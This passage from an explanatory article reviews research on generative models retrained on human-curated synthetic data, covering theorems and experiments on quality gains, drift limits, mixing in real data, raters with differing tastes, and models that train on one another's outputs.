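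| no reference data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

Human-written reference stories would probably be better than G0's, which would make this trade less severe. But the reference share would still limit how far the average can rise above the reference data.

Theorem 2.3 in Ferbach and colleagues' paper proves that quality, as the raters judge it, stays above its starting level. When users pick one of K outputs and G0 matches the reference data, every later generator satisfies

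Eₜ[exp(r)] ≥ E_ref[exp(r)] + (λ/(1 + λ)³) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var_ref[exp(r)] / exp(r\*)

where "ref" marks averages over the reference data and r\* is again the highest reward that G0 can reach. The guarantee covers the average of exp(r), not of r itself, and it is loose. For the first row of the table, it promises a gain of 0.3 percentage points in average acceptance, while the actual gain is 16.6 points.

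Theorem 2.4 limits how far the generator can move. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), then the KL divergence from the reference data never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

Since one round can make an output at most K times as frequent, and every round mixes the reference data back in, no output can become more than 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)) times as frequent as in the reference data. With a choice among four pictures and λ = 0.1, the limit is 1.43 times, so excellent outputs that make up 1% of the reference data can never exceed 1.43% of the model's outputs. The theorem applies to four-way choices only if reference data makes up more than three-quarters of the training set.

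In a less restricted run on CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues mixed real photographs with curated images, set λ to 1/2 and rewarded the classifier's confidence. The same reward had made the class shares increasingly uneven when the model trained on curated images alone, but with the photographs included, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced. The average reward rose at first, then levelled off. Precision also rose, though by less than without the photographs. Theorem 2.4 covers λ = 1/2 only when users choose between two images. The researchers kept one generated image in 20, which suggests larger sets, so the theorem probably doesn't guarantee the balance seen in this run.

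### Adding new real data

Reusing old examples can't teach a model anything they don't contain. Bakshi and Chakraborty ask when new examples can teach it something more, even if they are mixed with generated data and nobody can tell the two apart. Developers who collect text from the web are in roughly this position.

In their model, each training example is new real data with probability f and comes from the latest model otherwise. If the batch in round t has nₜ examples, the expected squared error follows the rule

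Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) · R₀ + (1 − 1/nₜ) · (1 − f)² · Rₜ₋₁

The first term is new sampling error, which larger batches reduce. The second is error carried over from the previous model, which new real data reduces. With large batches of constant size, the error settles at about 5.3 times G0's when 10% of the data is new and real, and at 1.33 times G0's when half is, so later models never beat G0 if the batches don't grow.

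If the batches grow without limit, the error approaches zero for any constant real share f above zero. For example, if 10% of the data is new and real and each batch is twice as large as the last, the error rises by 31% in the first round, falls below its starting level in the fifth, and reaches 32% of that level in the tenth. The error also approaches zero if the real share shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly and the batches grow fast enough. A real share proportional to 1/t and batches proportional to t² meet this condition.

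The generated data contributes nothing to this improvement. By the tenth round of the doubling example, the batch contains about 102 times as many new real examples as G0 had. A developer who could identify those examples and train only on them would cut the error to about 1% of G0's, instead of 32%. The result is reassuring about accidental contamination, but it gives no reason to add generated data on purpose.

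Accumulation can also hinder improvement when new real data is available, because early models' mistakes stay in the training set. In simulations with 50 categories and a share of real data that fell in proportion to 1/t, accumulation prevented the error from approaching zero even when the batches grew with t² or t³.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove, more generally, that if the second training set is generated from the first with no new information about the true distribution, no method of learning from the second can beat the best method of learning from the first. This is close to gwern's objection to harsimony. Human verdicts add information about which outputs people like, but not about how often each kind occurs in human work. Bakshi and Chakraborty mention human feedback as another possible source of information and leave it to future research. In the film-plot experiment, perplexity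 fell in one of the two versions that added unseen human-written plots in each round, although the paper is inconsistent about which one.

### Raters who want different things

A loop can also stay varied without any real data if its raters disagree in the right way. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which a fraction q of selections follow one reward, r₁, and the rest follow another, r₂. When each selection is from a very large set,

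pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · ( q · exp(r₁(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r₁)] + (1 − q) · exp(r₂(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r₂)] )

The two denominators keep the loop balanced. If the outputs that the second group likes become rare, Eₜ[exp(r₂)] falls, so the formula multiplies those outputs by a larger factor. This happens because the second group always makes 1 − q of the selections and concentrates them on whichever of its favourites remain.

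Suppose 60% of raters prefer comedies to tragedies by 9 to 1, and the other 40% prefer tragedies by the same ratio. The loop settles at 62.5% comedies and 37.5% tragedies. The hostile minority in the previous section kept bad stories in the output by the same mechanism. Nothing in the loop separates unusual taste from bad taste, so the developers have to decide whose ratings to use.

An ordinary accept/reject filter doesn't have this balance. If each group accepts 90% of the stories it prefers and 10% of the others, the combined acceptance rates are 58% for comedies and 42% for tragedies. An even split becomes 25 comedies to 1 tragedy after ten rounds. Developers could restore the balance by giving each group a fixed quota of the accepted set, because the formula then applies with acceptance rates in place of exp(r). Training a single discriminator on everyone's pooled verdicts would lose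 the balance again. With quotas, the raters as a whole would accept 52% of the balanced mix, which is less than the 58% they would accept if every story were a comedy.

### When disagreement is enough

Falahati and colleagues' proof requires several conditions:

- Both rewards have upper and lower limits.
- The outputs that nearly maximise one reward don't overlap with those that nearly maximise the other, and G0 already produces some of each.
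- All other outputs lose ground in every round. This rules out, for example, a tragicomedy that both groups like well enough for it to spread.
- Each group likes the other's favourites much less than its own.

The last condition determines how the final mix divides. Let κ₁ be the most that r₁ can favour an output from the second group's region relative to one from its own, and let κ₂ be the same for r₂. If the first region's share converges, its final value lies between

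(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

In the comedy example, both κs are 1/9, so the final share of comedies must lie between 55% and 67.5%. As the two tastes move further apart, the range narrows to q. Falahati and colleagues point out that q is also the outcome of a weighted Nash bargain, a standard formula for a fair compromise, when each group's weight equals its share of the selections.

The theory mainly describes choices from large sets. In the comedy example, when raters choose from a very large set, tragedies survive if more than 10% of raters prefer them. That threshold rises to 18% with ten stories and 30% with four. When raters compare only two stories at a time, as in most of the company projects described earlier, no minority can protect its favourites.

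Disagreement among raters also preserves variety only between groups, because selection still favours the highest-scoring outputs within the range each group prefers. If there were two groups and each had a single favourite story, the loop would end with two stories.

The experiments are consistent with this. Falahati and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 setup as Ferbach and colleagues, but each simulated preference favoured a different class. The table converts their entropy figures into the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. A lower Fréchet inception distance is better.

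| Preferences | Equivalent number of classes | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, split 70/30 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, split 60/40 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, equal | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Four, equal | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 | 35.9 |

A 30% minority preserved almost no diversity, and even five equal preferences left the model with the equivalent of about half of the ten classes. The smaller distance from the original collection doesn't necessarily mean that individual images were better, since covering more classes reduces that distance by itself.

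In a simpler experiment, where the two groups preferred points near different centres, the model kept both clusters only if the centres were more than about 2 units apart. When they were closer, it collapsed to a compromise between them. Slight differences of taste, which are probably the most common kind, may therefore do little to preserve variety.

### Models that train on one another's outputs

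So far, each generator has trained on its own line of outputs. But text and pictures on the web come from many models, so a developer who collects them may train on outputs that another company's users selected. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* presents a theory of two such models, each trained on real data, generated outputs from both models, and outputs that people have selected. If both use enough real data, the pair settles on a stable result, but a larger share of selected data can then make a model match its own raters' preferences less well.

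The paper's worked example pairs a model that writes captions with one that makes images. The caption model's raters want more of one feature, and the added selection for it raises that feature by 1 unit and lowers a second feature by 1 unit. The image model then changes in response to the new captions, and the caption model learns from the image model. Once both models stabilize, the first feature is 0.5 units lower than it would be without the added selection.

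With the numbers in the paper, however, the two models would never reach that point. Each exchange between them reverses one part of any deviation and makes it 1.64 times as large, so they would swing further away each time. Even without this instability, the first feature can end lower although selection favors raising it. Suppose instead that the image model passes back half of any change in the second feature and adds three-quarters of that change to the first. The second feature then settles 2 units lower, which takes 1.5 units from the first. Selection adds only 1 unit, so the first feature again ends 0.5 units lower.

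Raters could avoid the problem by selecting only for the feature they care about, but they judge whole captions, and features often occur together. In a test with two simple statistical models, when the models were strongly linked, more selection for the first improved its match with its own raters but worsened the second model's match with its raters. The researchers also tested image models, with one set of raters wanting warm colours and the other cool, and language models that summarised or paraphrased. They report that more selection didn't necessarily improve alignment in their experiments.

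Real data limits the harm here as well. The paper proves that, above a certain share of real data, the difference from training on real data alone is at most proportional to the share of generated data. This limit applies to gains as well as losses.

Less is known about variety across a network of models. According to the same paper, Hu and colleagues found new patterns of collapse in a 2025 experiment in which several models reused one another's outputs. Sharing outputs can make each model more varied while making the models more alike. Suppose one story service has raters who accept 90% of comedies and 10% of tragedies, and another has raters with the opposite taste. If each trains only on its own accepted stories, the first eventually produces only comedies and the second only tragedies. If both train on an equal mix of the two accepted sets, they become identical after one round and settle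 at half comedies and half tragedies. Each service is then more varied than if it had trained alone, but its raters accept only 50% of its stories instead of 90%.
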